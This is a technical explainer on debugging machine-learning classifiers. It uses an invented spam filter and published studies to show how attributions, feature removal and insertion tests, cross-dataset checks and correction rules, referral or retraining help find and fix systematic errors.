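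"Verify" has the largest attribution in both patterns, so a large value for it does not distinguish the errors from spam that the filter caught. The group stands out because its messages come from known senders, but "verify" outweighs that evidence and is the main reason the filter marks them as spam. When the engineers read the 30 messages, they find 24 genuine notices, such as a bank's request to verify a payment, and 6 frauds sent from faked addresses. All 30 have exactly the same SHAP values, so the engineers cannot use the attributions to separate the notices from the frauds.

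## Checking that the suspected feature causes the errors

In the group of 30 messages that the invented spam filter mostly got wrong, "verify" is the obvious suspect. But the word has the same attribution in the 6 messages that the filter got right, because the calculation never uses the true label. The actual fault could be any of these:

- The classifier relies on a shortcut feature, such as the watermark on the horse pictures.
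- The classifier lacks a feature that it needs. "Verify" may be reasonable evidence of spam, and the filter fails because it ignores the sender's domain.
- The label is wrong. Somebody marked a fraud as genuine, and the filter was right.
- The input is ambiguous, and careful people would also disagree about it.

Only in the first case is the feature with the large attribution itself the problem.

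*How to build trust in AI systems with misclassification detectors* (Johnsen, De Cauwer et al., 2025) suggests ways to examine a single doubtful prediction, such as looking up similar past errors. For a handwritten 9 that a network misclassified as a 5, Johnsen and colleagues retrieved the five most similar training images that the network had also misclassified as 5s. They describe this as generating hypotheses rather than testing them, and the same is true of reading attributions. To test a hypothesis, engineers have to change inputs, check labels and try other data.

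### Attributing the loss instead of the score

A loss function measures how wrong an output is, given the true label. For a filter with spam score p, the usual choice is −ln(1 − p) for a genuine message and −ln(p) for spam. A *loss attribution* divides this number among the features. The Shapley formula stays the same, but v(S) is now the expected loss when only the features in S are known. A feature gets a positive value if it made the prediction worse and a negative value if it made the prediction better.

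In the invented group, the bank notice and the fraud from a faked address have identical SHAP values for the score. With unrevealed features at their means, as before, their loss attributions differ:

| Message | Starting loss | "Verify" | Link | Known sender | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bank notice (genuine) | 0.64 | +1.86 | +0.90 | −0.36 | 3.05 |
| faked notice (spam) | 0.74 | −0.54 | −0.30 | +0.14 | 0.05 |

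(The row sums may be off by up to 0.01 because of rounding.) "Verify" accounted for most of the increase in loss on the first message and most of the decrease on the second. The difference comes entirely from the label, so engineers can compute loss attributions for the development set but not for new mail, which has no labels.

Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, used loss attributions to look for faults in a model that predicts how long a hospital procedure will take. They trained the model on the first year of a dataset of 147,000 procedures with 2,185 features, and treated the next three years as if the model were in use. Two-thirds of the way through the data, they deliberately swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13. The swap was not visible in the model's average loss, but the loss attribution for room 6 changed sharply when it happened.

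The same plots also showed two problems that the researchers had not introduced deliberately. The attribution for general anaesthesia had a short spike, which the researchers traced to a temporary configuration fault in the hospital's electronic records. The feature for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, lowered the loss at first and raised it later, because changes in technology and staffing had altered how long the treatment took.

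Loss attributions can also miss a fault. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2022), in *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values*, trained a classifier on US health survey data from 1999 to 2008 to predict who would die. In the test data for 2011 to 2014, they changed body weight from kilograms to pounds. The loss attributions for weight clearly revealed the mistake among people who died, but not among those who survived. The classifier treated a higher weight as protective, so the inflated weights only made its correct predictions for survivors more confident.

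Chen and colleagues also checked that the two kinds of attribution pick out different features. The average loss fell when they hid features with positive loss attributions. It rose when they hid features with positive output attributions, and also when they hid features with negative ones.

However, a loss attribution can't identify a missing feature or a wrong label. The sender's domain would still get zero. If somebody had labeled the faked notice as genuine, "verify" would get +1.86 because it pointed to the correct answer.

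### Removing or replacing the feature

A more direct test is to change the suspected feature, leave everything else the same, and run the classifier again. Removing "verify" from the bank notice lowers its log-odds from 3 to 0 and its score from 0.95 to 0.50. Removing the link instead would lower the score only to 0.73, and changing the sender to an unknown one would raise it to 0.98. "Verify" is therefore the main reason for the high score.

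But a score of 0.50 favors neither spam nor genuine mail. Removing "verify" takes away evidence of spam without adding evidence that the message is genuine, and the scores of the 6 frauds also fall to 0.50. The test confirms that the filter relies on "verify", but ignoring the word would not help it tell notices from frauds. This suggests that the filter lacks a feature that distinguishes them.

The result also depends on what replaces the feature. If the engineers set "verify" to its mean of 0.2 instead of 0, the score falls only to 0.65, but no real message has a value of 0.2 for this feature. With images, a grey patch over the suspected area may look so unusual that the classifier reacts to the patch itself.

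Ates, Aksar and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning on Multivariate Time Series Data*, avoided invented values by copying replacements from real examples. Their main data came from a supercomputer, with 839 measurements over time for each run, such as memory use and network traffic. The classifier decides from 45-second windows whether a run is healthy or has one of several performance problems. For a misclassified window, the method works like this:

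1. Find similar training windows that belong to the true class and that the classifier gets right.
2. Take one of them and try copying each of its measurements into the misclassified window, one at a time.
3. Keep the replacement that raises the probability of the true class most.
4. Repeat with the remaining measurements until that probability reaches 0.95.
5. Do the same with the other training windows and keep the best result, which is usually the one with the fewest replacements.

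Most explanations needed fewer than three measurements, though some needed up to ten. (The researchers also built a faster version that searches partly at random.)

They then tested whether the explanation of one error also applied to others. For each error of a random forest classifier, they copied the same measurements from the same training window into other test windows with the same true class and the same wrong prediction. On average, this corrected over 40% of those predictions. For errors where the classifier mistook an overloaded processor for a cache problem, every replacement corrected all the other errors of that kind.

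This is useful evidence that the errors had shared causes, and few studies of explanations go as far. But an average not far above 40% also suggests that windows with the same wrong label were often misclassified for different reasons. The result also doesn't prove that the original measurements caused the errors. The replacements came from a window of the true class, so they may have added enough new evidence to outweigh everything else. Copying an equal number of randomly chosen measurements would have been a useful control.

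### Adding the feature to inputs the classifier gets right

If a feature causes errors, adding it to correctly classified inputs should produce new errors. Suppose the engineers take 100 genuine messages that the filter classifies correctly, 70 from known senders and 30 from unknown ones. None of them contains "verify" or a link. Adding "verify" raises the scores from 0.12 to 0.73 for known senders and from 0.27 to 0.88 for unknown ones, so all 100 predictions flip to spam. As a control, the engineers add a link instead, which flips only the 30 messages from unknown senders and leaves the other 70 at exactly 0.50.

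"Verify" is therefore enough to cause an error, but the classifier is highly confident in that error, with a score above 0.95, only if the message also has a link. The test is valid because adding the word doesn't turn a genuine message into spam. Johnsen and colleagues point out that it can be hard to know how to change an input without changing its true class.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, ran an insertion test on chest X-rays. They trained neural networks to detect COVID-19 in these images, following the designs of earlier published systems. Heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often also the image edges and the letters marking the patient's left or right side. The style of these letters differed between the sources of the positive and negative images.

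The researchers swapped the letters between a positive and a negative image. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. In another test, they moved the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where shoulders usually appear in positive images.

| Change | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Random patches with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive image gets the negative image's letters | 10.00 | 4.37 | 0 of 1,000 |
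| negative image gets the positive image's letters | −13.86 | −0.01 | 4 of 1,000 |
| shoulders moved in a negative image | −11.24 | −4.77 | 4 of 1,000 |

(The last column follows from the paper's p-values, which are the number of larger effects plus one, divided by 1,001.)

These effects are large, and the random patches show that an arbitrary edit would not have produced them. But none of the three changes flipped the prediction (the scores afterwards were 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01), so the networks must also have relied on other cues. To change many cues at once, the researchers trained a second kind of network to redraw negative X-rays as positive ones and vice versa. It altered the letters, the edges and the lungs, and the classifiers reliably assigned the redrawn images to the opposite class.

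Newer methods describe the suspected cause in words, which makes it easy to mistake a suggestion for a test. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, introduced a method called FaithTrace. It starts with 130 candidate phrases for each prediction and uses CLIP, a model that compares pictures with text, to find out how the classifier's internal features would have to change to match each phrase better. It then computes

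influence = g(z + εv) − g(z)

Here z is the list of internal features for the image, v is the direction for the phrase, ε is a small step, and g is the output for the predicted class. The explanation consists of the phrases with the largest influence.

In one example, a classifier mistook a jay for a little blue heron. FaithTrace produced the phrase "wetland habitat", while two older methods produced "bird in motion" and a phrase about foraging. Both of the older methods' phrases had slightly negative influence. Most training pictures of little blue herons show wetlands, and Yamauchi and colleagues conclude that a misleading correlation with the background caused the prediction.

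That is plausible, but they didn't test it. They didn't replace the background of the jay picture, or put a wetland behind jays that the classifier recognised to see how often its prediction changed. A positive influence means that moving the internal features towards "wetland" would raise the output for heron, not that a wetland in this picture caused the error. A phrase might not describe the picture at all, because 100 of the 130 phrases came from a language model that received only the name of the predicted class.

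FaithTrace also did better than the older methods on 100 misclassified images for each of five classifiers. But the researchers measured success by the same kind of influence that FaithTrace uses to choose its phrases, so this comparison doesn't establish what caused the errors either.

### Correlated features and wrong labels

Changing one feature at a time can fail when several features carry the same information. Ates and colleagues examined a run with a network problem that a second classifier had classified as healthy. They had to replace six network measurements together to correct the prediction. Some counted packets of data and others counted flits, the smaller units that make up packets. Changing the packet counts without the flit counts had no effect, so an engineer who tested only the packet counts would have wrongly concluded that they didn't contribute to the error.

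Engineers should therefore also remove related features as a group. In the invented filter, removing "verify" lowers the bank notice's score by 0.45, and removing the link lowers it by 0.22. Removing both lowers it by 0.83, to 0.12. This is more than the sum of the separate effects, 0.67, in this case because the sigmoid is curved.

Correlations also affect which feature becomes the suspect. Observational SHAP values, a common version, spread credit among correlated features, so a feature that the classifier never uses can get a value because it is correlated with one that the classifier does use. Chen and colleagues prefer the interventional version for finding faults because it breaks the correlations and gives credit only to features that the model's calculation depends on. But it scores unrealistic inputs. Ates and colleagues give the example of a measurement whose 75th percentile is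 lower than its median.

Engineers should check labels before attributing errors to a feature, because mislabelled messages are often overrepresented in a list of errors. Suppose 20 of the 2,000 messages in the invented development set (1%) are mislabelled, and the filter classifies 19 of them correctly. Those 19 will look like errors and make up almost a fifth of the 100 errors on the list. For the 24 genuine notices, the engineers contact the senders and confirm every label.

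Ambiguous inputs need a different check, such as having two people label them independently. In the run with the network problem, the replacements all increased network traffic. The classifier may have missed the problem because it was mild.

### Repeating the test on data from another source

Removing a feature tests how the classifier uses it, but doesn't measure how often the feature leads to errors. Removing "verify" lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.50 both in the first example and at the second company. However, only 5% of the messages that scored 0.95 were genuine in the first example, compared with 80% at the second company. Only comparing the two sources shows that the same reliance on the word is mostly harmless in the first case but seriously harmful in the second.

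This comparison produced the strongest evidence of a problem in the chest X-ray networks. The first dataset combined 112,120 negative images from one US hospital with 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites, so any difference between the sources was also a difference between the classes. The second dataset had 96,270 negative and 1,596 positive images, all from a single region of Spain. The researchers trained networks on each dataset and tested each network on new images from both.

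DeGrave and colleagues measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. They report that on images from elsewhere, the AUC fell from 0.992 to 0.76 with one training set and from 0.995 to 0.70 with the other, so the networks lost 47% and 60% of their advantage over guessing.

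The researchers tested several other possible causes of the drop. Simpler networks did no better on the outside images. The labels might also have meant different things. Positive images in publications probably show visible disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some positive X-rays may have looked normal. The researchers therefore counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the drop remained.

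A comparison with other data also exposed a shortcut in speech recordings. In *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) studied the Pitt corpus, the largest public collection for detecting Alzheimer's from speech, in which people describe a picture. They selected 255 recordings of people with probable or possible Alzheimer's disease and 242 of healthy people, and trained wav2vec 2.0, an existing speech model, to tell the two groups apart. They then trained it again on only the silences between words. For comparison, they used Mandarin recordings of people describing a picture, and they repeated everything after removing background noise and evening out the volume.

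| Recordings | Accuracy on full recordings | Accuracy on silences |
|---|---|---|
| Pitt, original | 97.2% | 98.9% |
| Pitt, cleaned | 82% | 63.1% |
| Mandarin, original | 81% | 57.3% |
| Mandarin, cleaned | 80.7% | 58.8% |

A classifier could diagnose almost perfectly from the silences in the original Pitt recordings, probably because background noise differed between the two groups. Cleaning the recordings removed most of this advantage. Cleaning hardly affected the Mandarin results, so it apparently didn't destroy the useful information in the speech.

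The table shows that the data contain a shortcut, but not that a particular classifier used it, because the researchers trained a new model for each entry. For more direct evidence, they trained a model only on the interviewees' speech and then ran it on the interviewer's voice. It still predicted the interviewee's diagnosis with 83.1% accuracy, compared with 64.1% for the Mandarin recordings. Interviewers may speak differently to people with dementia, which could explain part of this result, but the gap between the two collections suggests that recording conditions also contributed.

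Researchers can also search a dataset for one suspected shortcut at a time. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes models that each detect a single cue. The models could separate positive from negative X-rays by image sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public COVID-19 dataset, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had assembled.

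A large drop in performance on outside data is strong evidence of a shortcut, but a small drop is only weak evidence against one. DeGrave and colleagues found that patient position differed between positive and negative images in similar ways in both of their datasets. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, in images from other hospitals. A classifier can exploit such cues and still do well on outside data. Outside data is most informative when the suspected feature is no longer correlated with the label. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports the researchers' advice that every institution should collect both positive and negative cases, which would stop differences between institutions from revealing the diagnosis.

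## Choosing between changing outputs, referral and retraining

The invented spam filter gets most of a group of 30 messages wrong. The engineers can change its output for these messages, hand them to a person, or retrain the filter. The choice depends mainly on how many of the group's outputs are wrong and how harmful each kind of mistake is.

### When flipping an output pays

With two classes, the simplest correction is to flip the output for every message in the group, here from spam to genuine. This repairs the existing errors but turns the correct outputs into new ones. Suppose a share e of the group's outputs is wrong, an existing error costs a, and a newly made error costs b. In a group of n messages, flipping removes e·n errors and creates (1 − e)·n new ones, so it pays when

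e·a > (1 − e)·b, or equivalently e > b/(a + b)

If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. In the filter's group, e is 24/30, or 0.80. Flipping the outputs corrects 24 notices but lets 6 frauds through, so the errors in the development set fall from 100 to 82 and accuracy rises from 95.0% to 95.9%.

But a blocked notice is usually a nuisance, while a phishing message that gets through can expose somebody's password. If letting a phishing message through is five times as harmful as blocking a notice, flipping the outputs reduces harm only when notices make up more than 5/6 of the group, or 0.83. This group has four notices for every phishing message, so the share is only 0.8. Counting a blocked notice as 1, leaving the outputs alone gives a total harm of 24 and flipping them gives 30, even though flipping is more accurate. Flipping would reduce harm only if a missed phishing message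 were less than four times as harmful as a blocked notice.

Thirty messages are also too few to decide a close case. A 95% confidence interval for the group's error rate runs from about 0.63 to 0.90, which is entirely above 0.5 but includes 0.83. The true rate is probably below 0.80, because the engineers picked this group for its high error rate, and rates picked that way tend to fall on new data.

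### Referral and more than two classes

Let c be the cost of having a person check one message, including the cost of the delay. If that person is always right, the costs per message are:

| Action | Cost per message | With e = 0.80, a = 1, b = 5, c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| leave the output | e·a | 0.80 |
| flip the output | (1 − e)·b | 1.00 |
| refer to a person | c | 0.20 |

Referral has the lowest loss when e lies between c/a and 1 − c/b, here 0.20 and 0.96. The whole confidence interval for e falls inside that range, so 30 messages are enough to justify referral, but not flipping. If the person reviewing referred messages misjudged a tenth of each kind, the loss from referral would rise to 0.38, still the lowest of the three options.

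However, referring one group leaves most errors in place. *Weakly Supervised Learners for Correction of AI Errors with Provable Performance Guarantees* (2024) evaluates a corrector by the share of correct decisions it accepts and the share of wrong ones it rejects. A rule that refers these 30 messages accepts 99.7% of the filter's correct outputs but rejects only 24% of its errors.

With more than two classes, a high error rate isn't enough to justify a new label, because the errors may belong to several classes. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general rule, which is to choose the label with the lowest expected cost. For a group of inputs, the expected cost of label j is

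cost(j) = Σₖ p(k) · C(j, k)

Here p(k) is the share of the group whose true class is k, and C(j, k) is the cost of assigning label j to an input of class k. Referral is another option, with cost c.

Suppose a version of the invented filter sorts mail into spam, personal mail and newsletters. It labels a group of 100 messages as spam, but only 40 are spam, while 35 are personal and 25 are newsletters. The error rate is 60%, yet "spam" is still the best single label if all mistakes are equally bad. If calling a personal message spam counts as a loss of 3 and every other mistake as a loss of 1, the total loss is 130 for "spam", 65 for "personal" and 75 for "newsletter". "Personal" is now the best label, even though more of the messages are spam. Referral would be better still if checking a message counted as a loss of less than 0.65.

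The shares p(k) should come from labelled messages, not from the classifier's own scores. SLDS LMU's *Advanced Machine Learning*, a set of lecture slides, applies the same rule to scores, provided one trusts the classifier. The filter's scores can't be trusted for the 30 messages, because it gives them a 95% probability of spam when the true share is 20%.

### What speaks for and against changing outputs

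Engineers often correct a model's outputs rather than retrain it because this is quick. Shankar and Garcia (2024), in *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, interviewed 18 machine-learning engineers. One engineer's model failed to recognise the Egyptian president because people write his name in many ways. Replacing the model would have meant relabelling all the training data, so the engineer added a rule that looks for similar spellings.

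A correction can also leave every other output unchanged. *Correction of AI systems by linear discriminants* (2018) warns that retraining can introduce new mistakes and damage existing skills, and says a good corrector must preserve those skills and earlier fixes. This requires the correction to apply only under a narrow condition. *Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) describes corrections that suppress a misleading feature on every input and so harm predictions that were fine.

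A rule such as "treat messages with 'verify' and a link from known senders as genuine" is also easy to read, date and delete. The rule uses only the message and the filter's output, so a company that rents the filter as an online service can apply it without access to the filter's weights.

The main drawback is that the fault stays in the model. The rule does not unblock the 16 genuine messages from unknown senders that the filter also blocked with high confidence, and the filter will block a bank's notices again if the bank starts writing from a new address.

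Corrections also accumulate over time. Shankar and Garcia found this with filters, which one engineer considered too risky to remove even after the models had improved. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues warned of an "improvement deadlock", in which improving one component makes the whole system worse. If a new version of the spam filter classified all 30 messages correctly, a leftover rule that reverses the output would make all 30 wrong, and a rule that sets the label to "genuine" would still let the 6 frauds through. Every new version of the base classifier therefore needs a test with each correction switched on and off.

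Sculley and colleagues suggest adding features to the original model so it can learn the distinction itself, or accepting the cost of a separate model. According to *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025), whether retraining is worthwhile depends on its full cost, the cost of mistakes and the model's future performance. If the invented company receives 2,000 messages a week, referring the group costs 6 units a week at the prices above. A retrained filter that cost 300 units and handled the group perfectly would take 50 weeks to pay for itself, or less if it also fixed other errors.

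### Retraining with the help of explanations

If the filter were retrained on the same three features, it would still have to give all 30 messages the same label, so it could do no better on them than flipping does. Training could match that result by lowering the weight for a known sender from −1 to below −4, but then messages from known senders that contain "verify" and no link would also change from spam to genuine. Only a new feature, such as the sender's domain, would allow a better result.

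When a model has the features it needs but has learned a wrong connection, altering the training data may help. Rizzi, Di Francescomarino and colleagues (2023), in *Explain, Adapt and Retrain*, automated this for models that predict how a business process will end, such as whether an insurer will accept a claim. Their data are event logs, which record the steps of each past case. They trained a random forest on the early steps of each case and set aside 16% of the cases as a development set. The procedure then works as follows:

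1. Compute SHAP values for every development case and keep the feature values with the most influence, such as "customer type = silver".
2. In each cell of the confusion matrix, find combinations of these values that occur often. Rizzi and colleagues call them frequent explanation itemsets.
3. Score each combination by how well it separates wrong from correct predictions of the same class. The score is the share of wrong predictions that contain the combination minus the share of correct ones that do. A combination found in 60% of false positives and 10% of true positives scores 0.5.
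4. Score combinations in the same way for how well they separate positive from negative predictions, and keep the best k from each ranking.
5. Set aside the training cases that match the combinations typical of correct predictions. Among the rest, find the cases that match the combinations typical of errors, and replace the suspect values with random ones.
6. Retrain on the altered and unaltered cases together.

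Without the third step, the procedure might randomise features that the correct predictions also depend on.

In a first test, the researchers deliberately put wrong labels into the training data of an artificial log of 4,800 insurance claims. In one version, only gold customers under 60 should have counted as positive, but the training labels included silver customers too. The procedure picked out "customer type = silver", and retraining raised the F1 score from 0.76 to 0.96. In two other versions it rose from 0.58 to 0.75 and from 0.59 to 0.70. (F1 is the F_β measure with β = 1, so precision and recall count equally. The figures average it over both classes.)

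They then used real logs and described each case to the classifier in three ways: by the activity at each position, by activities plus data such as age, or by rules about the order of activities. The table shows F1 before and after retraining with k = 3:

| Log and prediction | Activities | Activities and data | Order rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer care, whether certain tests occur | 0.57 → 0.57 | 0.56 → 0.62 | 0.57 → 0.59 |
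| Cancer care, whether one test follows another | 0.47 → 0.54 | 0.55 → 0.77 | 0.41 → 0.47 |
| Building permits, first municipality | 0.89 → 0.92 | 0.92 → 0.94 | 0.43 → 0.97 |
| Building permits, second municipality | 0.83 → 0.90 | 0.81 → 0.85 | 0.74 → 0.83 |
| Manufacturing, rejected work orders | 0.36 → 0.41 | 0.40 → 0.42 | 0.52 → 0.60 |
| Sepsis, return within 28 days | 0.49 → 0.50 | 0.46 → 0.46 | 0.50 → 0.56 |
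| Sepsis, type of discharge | 0.50 → 0.59 | 0.46 → 0.55 | 0.48 → 0.51 |

F1 rose in 19 of the 21 comparisons and stayed the same in the other two, with a median gain of 0.06. Larger values of k, which randomise more of the data, sometimes lowered F1. With k = 5, F1 fell from 0.50 to 0.46 for returning sepsis patients with order rules, and from 0.47 to 0.46 for the order of cancer tests with activities alone. With k = 10, it fell from 0.92 to 0.89 for the first municipality with activities and data, and from 0.50 to 0.49 for returning sepsis patients with order rules.

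The largest gain, from 0.43 to 0.97, looks more like the result of training that sometimes fails than of removing a wrong connection. The original model had apparently learned almost nothing, since about 80% of the cases in that log are negative and a classifier that called every case negative would score about 0.45. The retrained model scored 0.43 again with k = 5 and 0.97 with k = 10.

The smaller gains are consistent, but some of the test sets are tiny. The manufacturing log has 220 cases, so its test set, a fifth of the log, has only 44. Rizzi and colleagues also compared the retrained models only with the originals, not with models retrained after randomising arbitrary features, so it's unclear how much the explanations contributed.

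### Comparisons of retraining and later correction

Few studies compare the two approaches directly. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* lists dozens of remedies for shortcuts, only three of which work at prediction time.

Written corrections can save a lot of labelling. *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches* (Murty, Manning and colleagues, 2022) used corrections in plain English, such as "If review gives 1 or 2 stars, then label is negative". Fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) needed over 100 labelled examples to match one correction on reviews that mention stars, and over 100 to match seven corrections on recognising married couples in text. For slang, 16 examples were enough, but with more examples the model increasingly misread the same words in their ordinary sense.

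Their classifier had to learn to apply such corrections before deployment, so the method doesn't suit a finished model with fixed weights. Corrections can also depend on one another. Used together, the seven corrections for married couples raised F1 from 65.5 to 72.9, but six of them lowered it when used alone. Deleting one rule from a set may therefore also change the results on cases that rule doesn't cover.

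Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, ran thousands of evaluations of methods that equalise error rates between demographic groups. They found that adjusting the outputs of the most accurate model matched or beat every other method they could test. But the groups in that task are known in advance, whereas engineers who correct failure modes have to find the groups first.

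A later study favours retraining, provided that it targets the fault. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, worked with classifiers that first score understandable concepts, such as "beach" or "hooked beak", and then combine the scores into a label. Six people marked the concepts that they considered misleading. The researchers removed these from the model, and then either stopped there, retrained on the same data, or retrained with a method that breaks the link between the marked concepts and the labels. This table shows accuracy on the worst-served group when telling water birds from land birds:

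| Model | Original | Concepts removed | Ordinary retraining | Targeted retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | 71.9% | 74.4% | 72.5% | 79.4% |
| Post-hoc CBM | 25.8% | 13.9% | 33.2% | 51.9% |

After ordinary retraining, the second model relied on new background concepts, such as "water" and "bamboo", in place of the ones that people had removed. Targeted retraining did best on average, though its result for the second model varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 16 points. Removing concepts edits the model, so the experiment doesn't show how well a rule applied to the outputs would have performed.

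Retraining on even well-chosen examples may leave part of a shortcut in place. In *Stable but Wrong* (2026), adding a small meaningless patch to a picture changed 33.5% of an image classifier's predictions. Briefly training the classifier further on relevant counterexamples cut this to about 10%, compared with 1.2% for a classifier that had never learned the shortcut.

Engineers with access to the weights can also edit them without more training. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, split the change that fine-tuning made to a language model's weights into ordered components and kept only the leading ones. On a dataset of online comments, this reduced the performance gap caused by the shortcut by up to a factor of five and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. The method needs the weights from before and after fine-tuning, so the company that rents its spam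 filter can't use it.

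## Correcting outputs with rules

A correction rule has three parts:

- The *condition* picks out inputs. It can refer to the input's features, to the class or score that the classifier assigned, to attributions, or to a mixture of these.
- The *action* changes the output. It can flip the label, assign a particular label, lower the score or refer the case to a person.
- The *priority* decides which rule applies when several conditions match.

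*ARMS* (Aparício, Barata and colleagues, 2020) describes payment fraud systems in which a model scores each transaction, and rules written by experts then accept it, decline it or send it to an analyst. If several rules match, the one with the highest priority applies.

In the invented spam filter's development set, the filter marks 30 messages with "verify", a link and a known sender as spam, although 24 are genuine notices. Suppose 20 of the notices, and none of the 6 frauds, come from a list of domains that banks and payment services use. The engineers could write two rules for messages that the filter marks as spam:

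| Priority | Condition | Action |
|---|---|---|
| high | "verify", link, known sender, listed domain | label as genuine |
| low | "verify", link, known sender | refer to a person |

Twenty messages match both rules and reach the inbox, and the other ten go to a person. If the priorities were swapped, all 30 would go to a person and the domain rule would never take effect.

### Conditions on features and on attributions

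The engineers can write the referral rule in two ways:

- Refer the message if it contains "verify", has a link and comes from a known sender.
- Refer the message if the SHAP value is above 2 for "verify", above 1 for the link and below 0 for the known sender.

Both versions pick out the same 30 messages, because in a linear filter each SHAP value depends only on its own feature. But the SHAP version takes more computation, because SHAP values must be computed for every message before the rule can be applied. This is quick for models made of decision trees, but a company that rents its filter would have to score eight versions of each message to get exact values for three features, and over a million versions for 20 features.

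SHAP conditions are also less stable. Suppose the share of messages containing "verify" rises from 20% to 40% and the engineers update the averages. The word's SHAP value falls from 2.4 to 3 × (1 − 0.4) = 1.8, and the rule stops working, although neither the filter nor the notices have changed. Rules based on attributions also depend on the explanation method. *Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR* (2025) turns attributions into rules about measurements over time, and in one example SHAP and LIME emphasised different phases of the same signal. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) proposes replacing standard SHAP scores with corrected ones, which would require new thresholds in any rule built on the old scores.

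Feature conditions are usually easier to read, but not always. *Fairness Invariants* (2026) extracted 430 to 500 rules per neural network to describe where it makes discriminatory decisions, with an average of 14 to 18 conditions per rule. For images, attributions can be more readable. Conditions on single pixels can't describe a watermark, but a rule can use the condition "most of the relevance is in the bottom corner".

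A compromise is to use attributions to choose the features, then write the condition in terms of those features' values. *CFIRE* (2025) does this by finding sets of features that are often important together for one predicted class. Its rules describe how the classifier reaches both correct and incorrect outputs, so engineers would still need true labels to find the rules that cover mostly errors.

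### A layer of rules that users can edit

Daly, Mattetti and colleagues (2021), in *User Driven Model Adjustment via Boolean Rule Explanations*, built a layer for situations in which policy changes faster than the training data. In their example, a bank that used to require loan applicants to be over 30 now accepts those over 26. A classifier trained on old decisions will keep rejecting a 28-year-old. The layer works as follows:

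1. The classifier labels the application, and an explainer finds an if-then rule that matches it, such as "age over 30, income over 50,000 and a master's degree means approval". The explainer has learned these rules by imitating the classifier's outputs.
2. The layer checks whether a user has edited a relevant rule, here by changing 30 to 26.
3. If the edited rule gives a different label from the classifier's, the layer alters the application so that it falls on the other side of the old boundary. The 28-year-old's age becomes 31.
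4. The classifier labels the altered application.
5. Under a *soft constraint*, the layer returns this new label. Under a *hard constraint*, it returns the user's label whatever the classifier's second answer is.

The soft constraint has the advantage of testing whether age was the obstacle. If the classifier also rejects the applicant at 31, perhaps because of debts, the rejection stands. But the constraint works only if the classifier's second prediction is useful. For the invented bank notice, removing "verify" gives a score of exactly 0.50, which favors neither class.

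The researchers tested the layer on top of a logistic regression with four public datasets of 569 to 45,211 examples. A simulated user supplied the edits, using rules learned from all the labelled data, including the test examples. The results are therefore probably better than a real user could achieve.

In the main experiment, the classifier started with 20% of the data and the researchers retrained it as more arrived. Between retrainings, the layer with soft constraints improved accuracy and usually did better than hard constraints. Tic-tac-toe was the exception, because simple rules determine the winner exactly. In another experiment, the classifier under the layer was trained on only 2% of the data and never retrained. Retraining on newly labelled examples soon overtook the soft constraints, but the hard constraints beat retraining. Daly and colleagues suggest using a growing gap between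 the two kinds of constraint as a signal that the classifier needs retraining.

### A decision tree that changes few outputs

Daly's layer depends on a person who knows what to change. Suzuki, Iwashita and colleagues, in *Explainable and Local Correction of Classification Models Using Decision Trees* (2022), instead learn the correction from new labelled data. Their Local Correction Tree sorts inputs by their features, and each leaf of the tree adds a fixed correction to the base classifier's scores. Most leaves should add zero. The tree T minimises

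Σᵢ [ −log softmax(Sᵢ + T(xᵢ))_yᵢ + λ‖T(xᵢ)‖ ]

Sᵢ is the list of the base classifier's raw scores for input xᵢ, yᵢ is the true class, and T(xᵢ) is the correction. The first term is the usual loss after the correction. The second term, weighted by λ, penalizes the size of the correction. Because the penalty uses the length of the correction rather than its square, the correction is exactly zero in the many leaves where it would help only a little.

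As a simplified example, suppose the 30 invented messages share a leaf that shifts their log-odds by δ, with a penalty of λ|δ| per message. One fifth of them are spam, and the best shift lowers their score from 0.95 to 0.2 + λ. With λ = 0.1, the score becomes 0.30 and the messages count as genuine. With λ = 0.4, it becomes 0.60 and they still count as spam. When λ is above about 0.75, the leaf makes no correction.

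To build the tree, the algorithm tries many features and cut points at each node, computes the best correction for each side, and keeps the split with the lowest total. It then prunes the tree. In most of the experiments, it reset a leaf to zero if the leaf changed the labels of more than half of its examples, or if about half or more of those changes were wrong.

These settings suit small adjustments better than errors concentrated in particular groups. On the two largest datasets, a leaf needed at least 64 examples, so a group of 30 could not have had its own leaf. Even a larger group like the invented one would lose its correction in pruning, because all its messages have the same score and would change label together.

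The researchers split each of four datasets into old data for the base classifier and new data for the correction:

- Adult, the income data, here with 48,842 people. The new data contained more middle-aged people.
- Bank Marketing, with 41,188 clients, where the task is to predict who will open a term deposit. The new data contained more older clients.
- Cardiotocography, with 2,126 recordings from fetal monitoring. Unusual heart rates were mostly missing from the old data.
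- A set of 1,011 skin lesions. The base classifier saw only pictures, while the tree could also use a clinical checklist.

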